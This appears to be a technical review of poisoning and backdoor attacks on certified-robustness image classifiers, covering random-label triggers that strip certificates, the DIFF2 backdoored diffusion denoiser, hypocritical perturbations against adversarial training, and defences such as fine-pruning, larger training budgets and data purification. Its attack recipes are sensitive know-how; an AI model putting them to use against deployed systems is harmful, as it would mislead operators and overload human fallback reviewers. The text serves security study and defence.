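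The theorem shows only that attacked and unattacked inputs can both have certificates. This isn't enough to establish Cullen and colleagues' conclusion that a certificate provides no information about whether an input was attacked. If attacked images had smaller radii on average, as in two of the ImageNet comparisons above, a small radius would be weak evidence of an attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the radius may serve as a heuristic for ranking risks, though no theory supports it. The heuristic would be unreliable, because attacked images had larger radii on average in the CIFAR-10 results.

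A certificate guarantees only what its theorem covers, but that guarantee is still useful. Suppose the system receives an image with a certified radius of 0.5, and any attack changed the image by less than 0.5. The original image then lies within the radius, so it would have received the same label. The user doesn't know whether an attack took place, but does know that it would not have changed the prediction. Ghiasi and colleagues likewise accept that the certificates their attack spoofs are "still technically correct".

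Cullen and colleagues answer two objections of this kind. The first is that partial protection is better than none, and they reply that the word "guarantee" encourages users to neglect other defences. The second is that researchers write for specialists, and they reply that other people will eventually rely on the systems and may overestimate what the certificates cover. Both replies are predictions about how people will behave, and the paper includes no measurements of how users interpret certificates.

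Their definitions concern changes to test inputs, and they list backdoors among the attacks outside that scope. The argument still extends to poisoning, because the theorem makes no assumption about how the model was trained. But Mehra and colleagues' attack is poor evidence for the charge of false security. The radius shrinks along with the protection, so it doesn't mislead users about how large a change the prediction can withstand. Mehra and colleagues conclude that their attack can render the guarantees "ineffective", which is right only in the sense that the radii become too small to be useful, since the guarantees still hold.

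The criticism does apply to users who record only whether an image has a certificate. After the attack on MNIST, about 90% of the eights would still pass this check, although their ACR had halved. The criticism applies more strongly to triggers, because the radius around a wrong label can be large, so the user has no reason to doubt the label. In both cases, users mistake a guarantee about changes to one image for a guarantee about the training data, which would have to hold across different training sets.

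## Can an attacker remove certificates only from chosen inputs?

An attacker can remove certificates only from chosen inputs, at least for one family of certifiers. PACD shrinks the radii of a whole class, or of individual test images that the attacker has to pick before training. A trigger lets the attacker choose after training which images lose their certificates, while other images keep theirs. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) demonstrated this for certifiers that do not use randomized smoothing. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) attacked smoothing itself, but its measurements do not show whether the triggered images lost their certificates or received certificates for wrong labels.

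### Certifying before deployment and at run time

A developer who certifies only a held-out set of images before deployment has to assume that later inputs will resemble those images. An attacker can violate this assumption by adding a trigger to later inputs that none of the held-out images contains.

A system can also certify each input as it arrives and accept only certified predictions. It then abstains on any image that has lost its certificate, so the outdated results from the held-out set do no harm. But something else has to handle that image.

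Lorenz and colleagues call this the fallback. It may be a simpler and more robust model, a slower and more precise certifier, or a person. In one of their examples, a self-driving car that cannot certify its reading of a traffic sign asks the driver to take over. In another, an app store sends every program that its malware detector cannot certify to a human reviewer. If the system abstains on a share a of its inputs, its average accuracy is

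(1 − a) × (accuracy of the model) + a × (accuracy of the fallback),

and its average cost per input is

(cost of the model) + a × (cost of the fallback).

A person needs at least a few seconds for a decision that a network makes in milliseconds, so the second term can make up most of the total even when a is small. An attacker who raises a can therefore overload the reviewers without getting any wrong predictions accepted.

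An attacker can remove some certificates without any poisoning. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* points out that run-time checks also reject harmless inputs, and that an attacker can exploit this with small changes that keep the predicted class the same. Suppose a smoothed system requires a radius of 0.5 and an image has a radius of 0.58. A change of length 0.09 could in the worst case reduce the radius to 0.49, and the system would reject the image. The smoothing theorem limits this attack, because a change of length t can reduce the radius by at most t. An image with a radius of 1.5 would need a change of length at least 1.0.

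A trigger avoids this limit by being large. Lorenz and colleagues used a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the upper left corner. On a handwritten digit, where that corner is normally black, the square changes 16 pixels from 0 to 1, whereas the certificates in their experiments cover changes of at most 0.05 per pixel. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, note that certificates also do not protect against triggers that are physical objects or features of the scene.

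### Why random labels destroy the margin

The certifiers that Lorenz and colleagues attacked propagate bounds through the network. They start from the set of all images in which each pixel differs from the input by at most a chosen distance. For each layer, they compute linear upper and lower bounds on that layer's outputs over this set. The bounds at the last layer give a range for the score of each class. The certifier issues a certificate if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class. It uses no sampling or noise, so the certificate holds with certainty. Otherwise, the certifier abstains, although the prediction may still be robust, because the computed ranges are wider than the true ones.

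Suppose the predicted class has a score of 5 and the runner-up a score of 1, and the permitted changes can move each score by up to 1.5. The predicted class then scores at least 3.5 and the runner-up at most 2.5, so the certificate exists. If the two scores were 1.2 and 1.0, the ranges would overlap almost completely and there would be no certificate.

The poisoning attack trains the network to give all classes similar scores on images that contain the trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to ordinary training images, gives each one a label drawn at random from all the classes, and puts them in the training set. Because the labels are random, the network minimizes its expected loss on these images by giving every class the same probability, which is 10% with ten classes and leaves no margin. The network still learns large margins on images without the trigger, because their labels are correct.

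All of the added digits have a white square in the corner, and about nine in ten have a wrong label, so this is not clean-label poisoning.

Lorenz and colleagues also consider an attacker who trains the model and sells it to the victim. This attacker doesn't need random labels, because he can add a term to the training loss that is positive whenever a triggered image would receive a certificate. The term falls to zero when another class's highest score reaches the correct class's lowest score. The rest of the loss trains the network to be accurate and certifiable on clean images.

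### How many certificates the trigger removes

The main experiments used small fully connected networks on MNIST. Poisoning added 1% extra images to the training set. The victim used ordinary training, adversarial training, or "provable" training, which includes the certifier's bounds in the loss. The table gives the percentage of test images with a certificate for changes of up to 0.02 per pixel. The last row compares the attack in which the attacker controls training with clean provable training.

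| Training | Clean images, no attack | Clean images, attacked | Triggered images, no attack | Triggered images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1% poison | 87.5 | 86.6 | 88.3 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial, 1% poison | 92.1 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 15.7 |
| Provable, 1% poison | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 33.8 |
| Attacker controls training | 97.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 14.6 |

Accuracy on clean images stayed above 98% in every case. A victim who tested accuracy and certification on clean digits would have found almost no sign of the attack.

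Suppose an app store receives 10,000 programs a day and its certifier has the rates in the third row. Without triggers, the store sends about 280 of them to the reviewers. If the attacker can put the trigger into 1,000 programs, the number rises to about 910. The damage depends on how many inputs the attacker can reach, which is why Lorenz and colleagues suggest hiding the trigger in a code library that many programs use.

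According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 1% of the data can reduce certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. In the experiments, however, the 95-point loss comes from an attacker who controls training. This attacker also trained the network to classify triggered images correctly, and it did so for 98.6% of them, about as many as without the trigger. The trigger reduced the share of images with a certificate for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel from 94.8% to zero. This is the clearest case of an attack that removes certificates without changing the predicted labels. It worked only at larger distances, since 95.7% of the triggered images still had a certificate for changes of up to 0.01.

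Poisoned data alone reduced the certified share by at most 77 points in the main experiments, and by about 85 points in a separate test of how much poison the attack needs. In that test, poisoning 0.5% of images reduced the certified share from 88.3% to 8.9%, and poisoning 1% reduced it to 3.5%. The table above gives 15.6% for what appears to be the same setting, so results seem to vary by ten points or more between trained networks. Poisoning also caused wrong predictions. The networks in the first two rows classified only about 30% of triggered images correctly, averaged over the five distances tested.

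The abstract of the published version, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023), says instead that poisoning 1% of the data can make the model unavailable for up to 100% of inputs with the trigger. This percentage is the total after the attack, not the increase the attack causes. In the earlier version, ordinary networks trained with 1% poison already certified none of the triggered images at a distance of 0.04, but without the attack they certified only 21% of them.

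Against provable training, the poisoning failed at the larger distances. With 1% poison, 84.7% of triggered images kept a certificate at 0.04 and 93.6% at 0.05. Lorenz and colleagues count a certificate whether or not the label is right, and most of these were for wrong labels, since the provably trained networks classified only 8.8% of triggered images correctly on average. They attribute this to provable training at a large distance, which rewards stable scores so strongly that the network settles on some arbitrary class and keeps predicting it. A tiny margin is enough for a certificate if the scores hardly change.

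The attack also worked on a convolutional network that sorts photographs of German traffic signs into 43 classes. For changes of up to 0.005 per pixel, the certified share of triggered images fell from 83.0% to 40.8% under provable training and from 47.3% to 13.1% under ordinary training. The attack was less well hidden here, because under ordinary training the certified share of clean images also fell, from 46.7% to 38.4%. A victim with a trustworthy baseline could notice that drop.

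Lorenz and colleagues certified the poisoned MNIST networks again with DeepPoly, another program that propagates bounds, and the certified shares changed by no more than half a point. In a deeper network with six convolutional layers, the certified share at 0.005 was 20% on clean images and 10% on triggered ones. The certifier could not prove anything for this network at 0.01, with or without poison. The evidence comes from small networks because the bounds become too loose in large ones.

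### Does the same trick work on smoothing?

Lorenz and colleagues think similar backdoors can probably be planted in smoothed classifiers, but they did not test this, and a brief search in October 2026 found no follow-up that has. It is unclear whether such a backdoor would remove certificates, because smoothing counts only which class wins on each noisy copy, not by how much. If random labels make the network's answer vary from one noisy copy to the next, p_A falls below one half and the procedure abstains. If they leave one class slightly ahead on every copy, p_A is close to 1 and the triggered image gets a large radius, probably around a wrong label. The results for provable training suggest this second outcome is a real possibility.

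### Three defences that look for the wrong thing

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing backdoor defences on an MNIST network poisoned with random labels.

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, since these may serve only the backdoor, and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. When it removed 96 of the 128 neurons in the second-to-last layer, the certified share of triggered images rose from 15.6% to 38.0%, and accuracy on them rose from 29.3% to 63.6%. Clean images still had a higher certified share (90.8%) and accuracy (97.8%), so the defence weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

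Neural Cleanse checks whether an unusually small change can make the network assign every image to one class. A conventional backdoor creates such a class, because the attacker wants one particular wrong label. An attack that uses random labels has no target class, and Neural Cleanse found no outlier. The third method, Trojan network detection, reconstructs inputs that strongly activate the network and checks whether the class scores change sharply. The scores of all classes changed by similar amounts, and the method did not flag the network.

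These defences all examine the trained network. Inspecting the training data might work better against this poison, because 600 digits with the same white square and mostly wrong labels should be easy to find. A less visible trigger would make them harder to find.

### Why a smoothed system has a denoiser

Li and colleagues' DIFF2 attack targets denoised smoothing, in which a denoiser cleans each noisy copy of an input before an ordinary classifier labels it, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the classifier on noisy images. Early versions of denoised smoothing used a denoiser trained for this purpose, and later ones use a pretrained diffusion model.

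A diffusion model suits the task because it is trained to remove Gaussian noise. Its training images have the form √κ·x + √(1 − κ)·z, where x is a clean image, z is standard Gaussian noise, and κ runs from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). Dividing by √κ gives x plus noise with standard deviation √((1 − κ)/κ). To denoise a copy made with smoothing noise σ, the program therefore picks the κ for which (1 − κ)/κ = σ², multiplies the copy by √κ so that it has the same form as the training images, and passes it to the model. For σ = 0.5, measured on the diffusion model's colour scale, κ is 0.8.

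Training such a model takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues mention one that took more than two weeks on eight GPUs. Most users download a trained model instead, and may never learn who altered it.

### How DIFF2 works

The attacker wants a denoiser that treats clean images normally but turns triggered images into adversarial examples. He first computes a single faint pattern, the size of the whole image, that makes his own classifier misclassify most images when he blends it in at a weight of about 5%. A normal diffusion model would remove this pattern along with the noise, so he fine-tunes the model on clean and triggered images, using the usual denoising loss for both, until it restores the pattern as faithfully as it restores the picture. The victim's classifier then receives a clean-looking image that still contains an adversarial perturbation.

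This indirect design helps the attack stay hidden. Li and colleagues also tried using a small, harmless-looking patch as the trigger and having the diffusion model itself add the adversarial perturbation. The attack worked, but training often collapsed, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 89.2% to 80.6%. With the faint pattern, accuracy fell only to 89.0%.

Li and colleagues measured certified accuracy on 500 test images with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. The figures are percentages.

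| Dataset | Radius | Normal denoiser, clean | Normal denoiser, triggered | Backdoored denoiser, clean | Backdoored denoiser, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 25.6 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 16.6 | 15.4 | 4.7 |

At radius 0.5, the trigger removes most of the certified accuracy, while clean images lose between two and three points. The results at radius 1.0 are hard to accept. An image with a certified radius of at least 1.0 also has one of at least 0.5, so certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, yet the reported figure for triggered images doubles between 0.5 and 1.0. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger perturbation disrupts the trigger, but certifying a larger radius does not add any perturbation. The figures would make sense if the rows for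 radius 1.0 came from a run with more smoothing noise, but the paper does not mention such a run. The normal system's reported certified accuracy of 48.3% at radius 1.0 is also far above the 28.6% that Sun, Mao and Vechev measured for a similar system.

The paper also lists a significance level of 0.5, whereas Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001. If this is the same quantity, each certificate could have an even chance of being too large. But the radii would change only slightly. With 8,500 of 10,000 copies in agreement, for example, the radius would be about 0.52 instead of just under 0.50. This difference cannot explain a fall from 59.8% to 8.7%.

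Certified accuracy leaves a bigger gap in the evidence because it counts only correct labels. A triggered image drops out of the count if the system abstains, certifies too small a radius, or certifies the wrong class. The third outcome may be common because the attack aims for misclassification. The system would then accept the image instead of passing it to its fallback, as it does when it abstains. Reporting the abstention rate on triggered images would have settled which of these happened.

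### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

In a second version of DIFF2, the victim downloads a clean diffusion model and fine-tunes it. The attacker only has to add images with the faint pattern to the fine-tuning data. The denoising loss uses no labels, so there are no wrong labels that could reveal the attack.

Li and colleagues tested this version on adversarial purification, a related defence that adds noise to an input, denoises it and classifies the result, without issuing a certificate. With a normal denoiser, the classifier mislabelled 11.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. This rose to 41.5% when 0.3% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, 74.9% at 1% and 79.1% at 2%. Clean accuracy stayed close to 89%. They did not measure certified accuracy for this version, so its effect on radii is an informed guess, based on the directly altered model doing well on both tasks.

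The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's classifier, but the attack works better when the attacker's own models resemble it. Patterns computed on a small ResNet succeeded against other convolutional networks about 78% of the time, but against a vision transformer only 35% of the time. Adding a transformer to the attacker's models raised success against the vision transformer to 57%. The pattern also has to cover the image. When Li and colleagues reduced it from 32 by 32 pixels to 16 by 16, success fell from about 80% to about 10%, so a small sticker on a real object would probably not work.

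### Countermeasures against DIFF2

The countermeasures, too, were tried only on purification. When the denoised image was limited in how far it could differ from the input, the attack still succeeded on 85.6% of triggered images. The limit also badly weakened the defence, reducing accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples to 33.4%. Pruning the neurons most sensitive to adversarial changes cut the targeted attack's success rate to below 20%, but clean accuracy fell below 25%.

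Adversarial training of the classifier reduced the attack's success rate further, to between 22% and 28%, with some loss of clean accuracy. An attacker who expected this defence and computed a stronger pattern against an adversarially trained network raised the rate back to between 50% and 62%. Li and colleagues also argue that Elijah, a detector for backdoors in image generators, would miss DIFF2 because Elijah searches for triggers in the starting noise and not in the input image. They report no measurement of this.

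The paper's own detection method adds noise to clean images until almost nothing of them remains, uses the diffusion model to generate new images from the result, and classifies those. A backdoored model tends to reproduce the trigger, so the classifier should assign most of the new images to the attacker's class. In a test on ten normal and ten backdoored models, this clearly distinguished targeted backdoors from normal models. The results for untargeted backdoors, which have no preferred class and are the kind used in the attack on certification, overlapped with those of normal models.

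### Comparison with PACD

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Trigger needed | Effect on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACD | Every training image of one class (10% of the data), labels correct | No | Large loss of radius in that class |
| Random labels | Adds 1% of images, most with wrong labels | Yes | Certified share falls by 0 to 8 points |
| Attacker controls training | The training loss and the model | Yes | Certified share falls by up to 1 point |
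| DIFF2, altered denoiser | The downloaded denoiser | Yes | Certified accuracy falls by 2 to 4 points |
| DIFF2, poisoned fine-tuning | 0.3% to 2% of the images, no labels involved | Yes | Accuracy hardly changes, certificates not measured |

PACD requires control over far more of the training data than the other attacks, but it requires no access after training. An attacker who can post pictures of ships online but never sees the victim's inputs could use PACD and none of the others. However, PACD reduces the certified radii of clean test images, so a developer who certifies each class separately might notice the damage.

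Trigger attacks, by contrast, need little or no training data, and tests on clean inputs reveal very little. If the victim downloads the attacker's denoiser, even the small loss on clean inputs may go unnoticed, because the attacker publishes the performance figures the victim will compare against. But the attacker has to get the trigger into every input he wants to affect.

Certifying at run time helps against some of these attacks, because an operator who logs abstentions would notice a sudden rise. Lorenz and colleagues advise building a fallback that can handle the full load, not just occasional hard cases. If the trigger instead produces certified wrong labels, the abstention rate stays normal and the operator can't detect the attack from the log.

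## Which changes to training reduce the damage?

Mehra and colleagues tried two changes to the victim's training, and neither restored the lost radius. Theory about adversarial training, a related defence that issues no certificates, suggests training against larger perturbations than the network will face in use. This works well against poisons that target adversarial training, though it somewhat lowers ordinary accuracy. However, the proof is about training loss and does not directly apply to certified radii.

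### Penalizing large weights

Weight regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, which limits how strongly the network can respond to any one pattern. Earlier work found that it reduces the effect of poisoning. Mehra and colleagues tested it on the digit 8 in MNIST at σ = 0.5, with three networks per setting. The table gives the ACR.

| Penalty coefficient | No noise in training, clean data | No noise, poisoned | Gaussian augmentation, clean data | Gaussian augmentation, poisoned |
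|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.48 | 0.73 |
| 0.0001 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 1.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 1.29 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

For networks trained without noise, the strongest penalty preserved most of the radius, but accuracy on the target class with clean data fell from 99% to 92%. With Gaussian augmentation, the same penalty did not improve the poisoned ACR, which was 0.72 with the penalty and 0.73 without it. The share of ACR lost to poisoning fell from 51% to 15%, but only because the penalty had already reduced the clean ACR by over 40%, from 1.48 to 0.85.

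The linear case suggests one reason why the penalty fails. A penalty on the slope w flattens the fitted line but doesn't move the threshold, which stays at the mean of the training inputs, where the poisons put it. In a deep network, the penalty can do more than flatten the function, because it also changes which patterns the network learns. Mehra and colleagues seem to have added the penalty only when they retrained the victim. An attacker who expected it could include it in the inner problem.

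The second change was to train MACER with more noisy copies per image than the attacker used to build the poisons. The ACR on ships still fell by 36% at σ = 0.25 and by 31% at σ = 0.5. Mehra and colleagues did not train a victim on the same poisons with the smaller number of copies, so the extra copies may have reduced the damage somewhat.

### Poisons aimed at adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training image, at every step, with the most damaging version that an attack can find within a fixed distance, called the training budget. Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

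Earlier experiments had shown that adversarial training largely neutralizes poisons meant to lower ordinary accuracy. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, asked whether the resulting networks are still robust. They define a stability attack as one that changes each training image xᵢ by some pᵢ, with ‖pᵢ‖ ≤ ε, to maximize

E [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

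where L is the loss, the average runs over clean test images x with labels y, and f is the network that the victim trains on the changed images. This is a bilevel problem like PACD's. But a stability attack increases the worst-case loss over all classes, whereas PACD reduces the ACR of one class.

Tao and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker can alter the whole training set. Their example is an organization that releases its data for outside assessment but does not want competitors to build a robust model from it.

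### Why easier training data can do harm

Their explanation uses a model with two equally common classes, y = −1 and y = +1. Each input has one strong feature, drawn from a Gaussian with mean y, and d weak features with mean ηy, where η is much smaller than 1. All features have the same standard deviation, s.

For example, suppose η = 0.1, s = 1/3 and there are 300 weak features. One weak feature has the correct sign only 62% of the time, but all 300 together identify the class almost perfectly. Ordinary training therefore gives each weak feature a weight of η, alongside a weight of 1 for the strong feature. An attacker who can shift every feature by ε = 0.2 at test time moves the weak means from 0.1 to −0.1, toward the wrong class. Accuracy then falls from nearly 100% to below 0.1%, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature is still 99.2% accurate under the same attack.

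Adversarial training finds this second classifier on clean data. Training with budget ε has the same effect as subtracting ε from each feature's mean, because the worst-case shift always moves features toward the wrong class. A feature whose remaining mean is zero or less gets no weight. A negative weight would not help, because the worst-case shift would then reverse direction. The table shows the means for the positive class in the example.

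| Training data | Strong feature | Weak features | Strong, after subtracting 0.2 | Weak, after subtracting 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Poison weakens every feature by 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Poison strengthens every feature by 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Theorem 1 covers the second row. If the poison weakens the features by an ε between η/2 and 1/2, adversarial training with budget ε still produces the robust classifier. Theorem 2 covers the third row. If the poison strengthens every feature by ε, the added ε cancels the subtraction and leaves the means of the clean data, so the victim gets the fragile classifier that ordinary training would have produced. Tao and colleagues call this poison a hypocritical perturbation because it makes the training data look easier to classify.

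PACD's attack on the linear classifier also makes the training classes easier to separate, but it does damage by moving one class and pulling the boundary along with it. The attack here moves both classes by equal amounts in opposite directions and changes which features the classifier relies on.

### How large a training budget is enough?

The victim can counter the poison with a larger training budget, which subtracts more from the mean of the weak features. By Theorem 3, a budget of ε + η is enough in this model to give those features no weight, and any smaller budget leaves them with some. In the example, a budget of 0.3 reduces their mean from 0.3 to zero.

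Theorem 4 gives 2ε for any data and any poison within the budget ε. For the two-line proof, let x′ be the poisoned version of a training image x, and z any point within ε of x.

1. By the triangle inequality, ‖z − x′‖ ≤ ‖z − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2ε.
2. The worst loss within 2ε of x′ is therefore at least as large as the worst loss within ε of x, and the same holds for the sums over all training images.

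A victim who trains with budget 2ε on the poisoned images thus minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss on the clean ones. Tao and colleagues conclude that this budget is "sufficient to ensure" robustness, but that is true only if training makes the bound small. This may be impossible, because if two images from different classes are less than 4ε apart after poisoning, their search regions overlap and no classifier can label every point in both correctly. The theorem also covers only the training images, so robustness on test images depends on generalization.

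### The measured gain and its cost

For real images, Tao and colleagues first trained a network adversarially for ten epochs with a small budget of 2/255. They then changed every training image by up to 8/255 per colour value to lower this network's loss. The method never simulates the victim's training, so poisoning CIFAR-10 took only about 36 minutes. The 8/255 limit is almost the same as the 0.03 used for PACD.

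The table shows results for ResNet-18. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with changes of up to 8/255. The weakening poison on CIFAR-10 comes from earlier work by Fowl and colleagues. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Poison | Training budget | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
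| CIFAR-10 | Weakening | 8/255 | 77.4% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Strengthening | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Strengthening | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |
| SVHN | None | 8/255 | 94.0% | 50.5% |
| SVHN | Weakening | 8/255 | 87.5% | 42.5% |
| SVHN | Strengthening | 8/255 | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 8/255 | 56.2% | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Strengthening | 8/255 | 62.2% | 18.7% |

The strengthening poison lowered robust accuracy on all three datasets but raised ordinary accuracy, so a victim who checks only ordinary accuracy might prefer the poisoned network. PACD, by contrast, lowered both accuracy and certified radius. The weakening poison lowered robust accuracy on SVHN by eight points, so it does more harm than Theorem 1 suggests.

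Another experiment supports the weak-feature explanation. Tao and colleagues slightly altered images so that a trained network would assign them to randomly chosen classes, then labeled the images with those classes. The only useful information left in such images is the fragile patterns the network relies on. A new classifier trained on them reached 56.8% accuracy on ordinary test images when the patterns came from the poisoned network, but only 27.5% when they came from a clean one.

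Raising the training budget to 14/255, or 1.75ε, brought robust accuracy back to the level of clean training. Ordinary accuracy was eight points lower than the poisoned network's, but only two points lower than the clean one's. The table has no clean network trained at 14/255, so the poison may still have done some damage. Data augmentation helped much less. Adding random noise to the training images raised robust accuracy by less than a point, to 36.3%, and the best of the four augmentations reached 40.1%.

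A victim who doesn't know ε has to find a suitable budget by trial and error, and each trial is a full adversarial training run. *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (2024) also found that budgets too large or too small weaken the defence. Training with the full 2ε can lower accuracy. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) measured ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 for poisons designed to destroy it, also with ε = 8/255. Against one of them, accuracy peaked at 76.5% with a training budget of 6/255 and fell to 61.7% at 16/255, which is 2ε.

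Validation data from the same source as the training data may give conflicting signs of damage. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) poisoned both the training and test images of CIFAR-100 with the strengthening method. As the poison budget rose, robust test accuracy fell, but the gap between robust training and test accuracy also shrank, and practitioners usually take a small gap as a good sign.

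### Does a larger budget protect certified radii?

Tao and colleagues did not test randomized smoothing, and Mehra and colleagues did not test larger training budgets, so the case for combining larger budgets with smoothing rests on analysis. The first difficulty is that Gaussian augmentation works differently from adversarial training in the Gaussian model. The noise widens the spread of every feature equally but does not change the means. With unlimited data, the best linear classifier therefore weights each feature by its mean in the training data, with or without noise.

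After the strengthening poison in the example, these weights are 1.2 for the strong feature and 0.3 for each weak one. The average ℓ2 distance from a clean test point to the boundary, which is also the point's certified radius, falls only from 2.00 to 1.91. The weakening poison gives the weak features negative weights, so the classifier is wrong on almost every test point and the ACR is close to zero. This poison does more harm than the strengthening one, the reverse of the ℓ∞ case. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift all 300 weak features by 0.2 at once, whereas an ℓ2 attacker has to divide a limited total length among them, so relying on weak features is much safer under the ℓ2 norm. Large drops in ℓ∞ robust accuracy are therefore weak evidence that the same poisons would shrink certified radii.

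The model also poorly describes how noise works in deep networks. It implies that training with noise gives no protection against poisons meant to lower accuracy, but Mehra and colleagues found that such poisons barely lowered the accuracy of networks trained with Gaussian augmentation.

Theorem 4 transfers better because its proof works for any norm and any loss. The victim could enlarge SmoothAdv's search to include every ℓ∞ change of up to ε followed by an ℓ2 change of the usual length. The enlarged region around a poisoned image contains the usual region around the clean one, so SmoothAdv's loss on the poisoned data with the enlarged search would be an upper bound on its usual loss on the clean data.

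However, a low loss does not guarantee a large radius. If the average probability that the smoothed network gives the correct class falls from 0.999 to 0.95, its loss rises only from 0.001 to 0.051, which could easily go unnoticed in an average over the training set. But the same fall in p_A nearly halves the radius, as happened to the eights.

The victim could try to use a poisoned training image's certified radius to bound that of its clean version. If the poisoned image has a certified radius R around its correct label, the clean version has a radius of at least R minus the ℓ2 distance between the two. PACD's budget on CIFAR-10 allows a distance of up to 1.66, more than any radius that sampling can certify at σ = 0.25, so the bound may guarantee nothing. At σ = 0.5, it guarantees at most 0.25. At σ = 1.0, it could guarantee up to 2.15, but that much noise greatly reduces accuracy. The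 guarantee would also apply only to training images, while PACD reduces the radii of test images.

A larger budget for SmoothAdv therefore seems worth testing, but nothing so far shows that it would restore the radii. PACD's attacker could also simulate the new training method in the inner problem, as he does for the other three methods.

### Screening the training data

Victims can also try to remove or repair poisons before training. The recent methods closest to this problem target poisons that make the network misclassify particular images. *SAGE* (2026) detects clean-label poisons by their similarity to a small set of examples that a forensic expert has verified as clean or poisoned. In tests against seven attacks, even a few verified poisons helped substantially, and the spread of clean examples across classes mattered more than their number.

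A victim of PACD would have difficulty applying either finding. He has no verified poisoned image until somebody recognizes one, and if every ship image in the dataset is poisoned, he would have to get clean ones from another source.

Detecting every poisoned image might not help much if the victim then discards them. Tao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of clean images and measured robust accuracy against a weaker attack than AutoAttack. With only 10% of the images clean, accuracy was 30.7% when they trained on the clean images alone and 41.5% when they kept the poisoned ones. With 80% clean, it was 49.8% and 50.6%, and a fully clean dataset also gave 50.6%. Keeping the poisoned images always helped, because they still contained useful information. PACD's main attack poisons every ship image, so discarding the poisoned images would leave no ships to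 learn from.

These results also suggest that clean images weaken the poison's effect. When 60% of the images were clean, robust accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than when all of them were. Adding trusted pictures of ships might therefore protect the ship class better than removing suspicious ones, although neither group measured the effect on certified radii.

Purification is meant to erase the poison while keeping the images. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) passes each training image through a network that rebuilds it from a learned codebook of 512 entries, which removes fine patterns that have no close match in the codebook. After this step, two strong clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 never succeeded, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 91%.

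The attacker in those tests poisoned only 1% of the data, and the purifier learned its codebook from the same poisoned dataset. If every ship contains a similar pattern, the purifier might learn it as a normal part of ships. Training the purifier on separate, trusted images would avoid this. Rebuilding the images could also remove detail that the classifier needs to recognize them under noise, so a test on PACD would also have to compare radii with and without purification on clean data.

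## What would a certificate have to assume to cover poisoning?

Larger training budgets, screening and purification may weaken the poisons tried so far, but an attacker can design new ones. A certificate that covers poisoning would have to hold for every change to the training data up to a stated size, just as a smoothing certificate holds for every change to the test image up to the certified radius. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) defines such a guarantee by treating training and prediction as a single function that takes a training set and a test input and returns a class.

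Let A be the training procedure, so that A(D) is the model it produces from the training set D, and let d(D, D′) be a measure of the distance between two training sets. A joint certificate for an input x is then the following statement:

For every training set D′ with d(D, D′) ≤ B, and every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < r, the model A(D′) returns the same class for x′ as A(D) returns for x.

With B = 0, this is an ordinary certificate for one fixed model. If x′ must equal x, it is a poisoning certificate, which covers changes to the training data but not to the test input. Lorenz and colleagues require the prediction to be correct rather than just unchanged.

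An ordinary certificate and a poisoning certificate for the same input do not together cover an attacker who both poisons the training data and perturbs the input. In the earlier worked example of a linear classifier, clean training put the threshold at 0.5, and an attacker who could move each negative training point by up to 0.2 could lower it to 0.4. A negative test point at 0.30 has a certified radius of 0.20 under clean training, and no poison within the budget changes its label, so it has both certificates. But an attacker who poisons the data and then moves the point by only 0.15, to 0.45, changes its label. The joint certificate for this point has a radius of 0.10.

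### How large a change to the data?

The distance d determines which attackers the certificate covers. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) count the samples that are in one training set but not in the other. Adding or removing an image increases this distance by one. Altering an image or its label increases it by two, because this removes the old sample and adds a new one. The distance doesn't limit how much any single image changes, so a certificate for a distance of ten covers an attacker who replaces five images with any others. For an attacker who can only change labels, Levine and Feizi count the flipped labels, and their training procedure can then rely on the images being unaltered.

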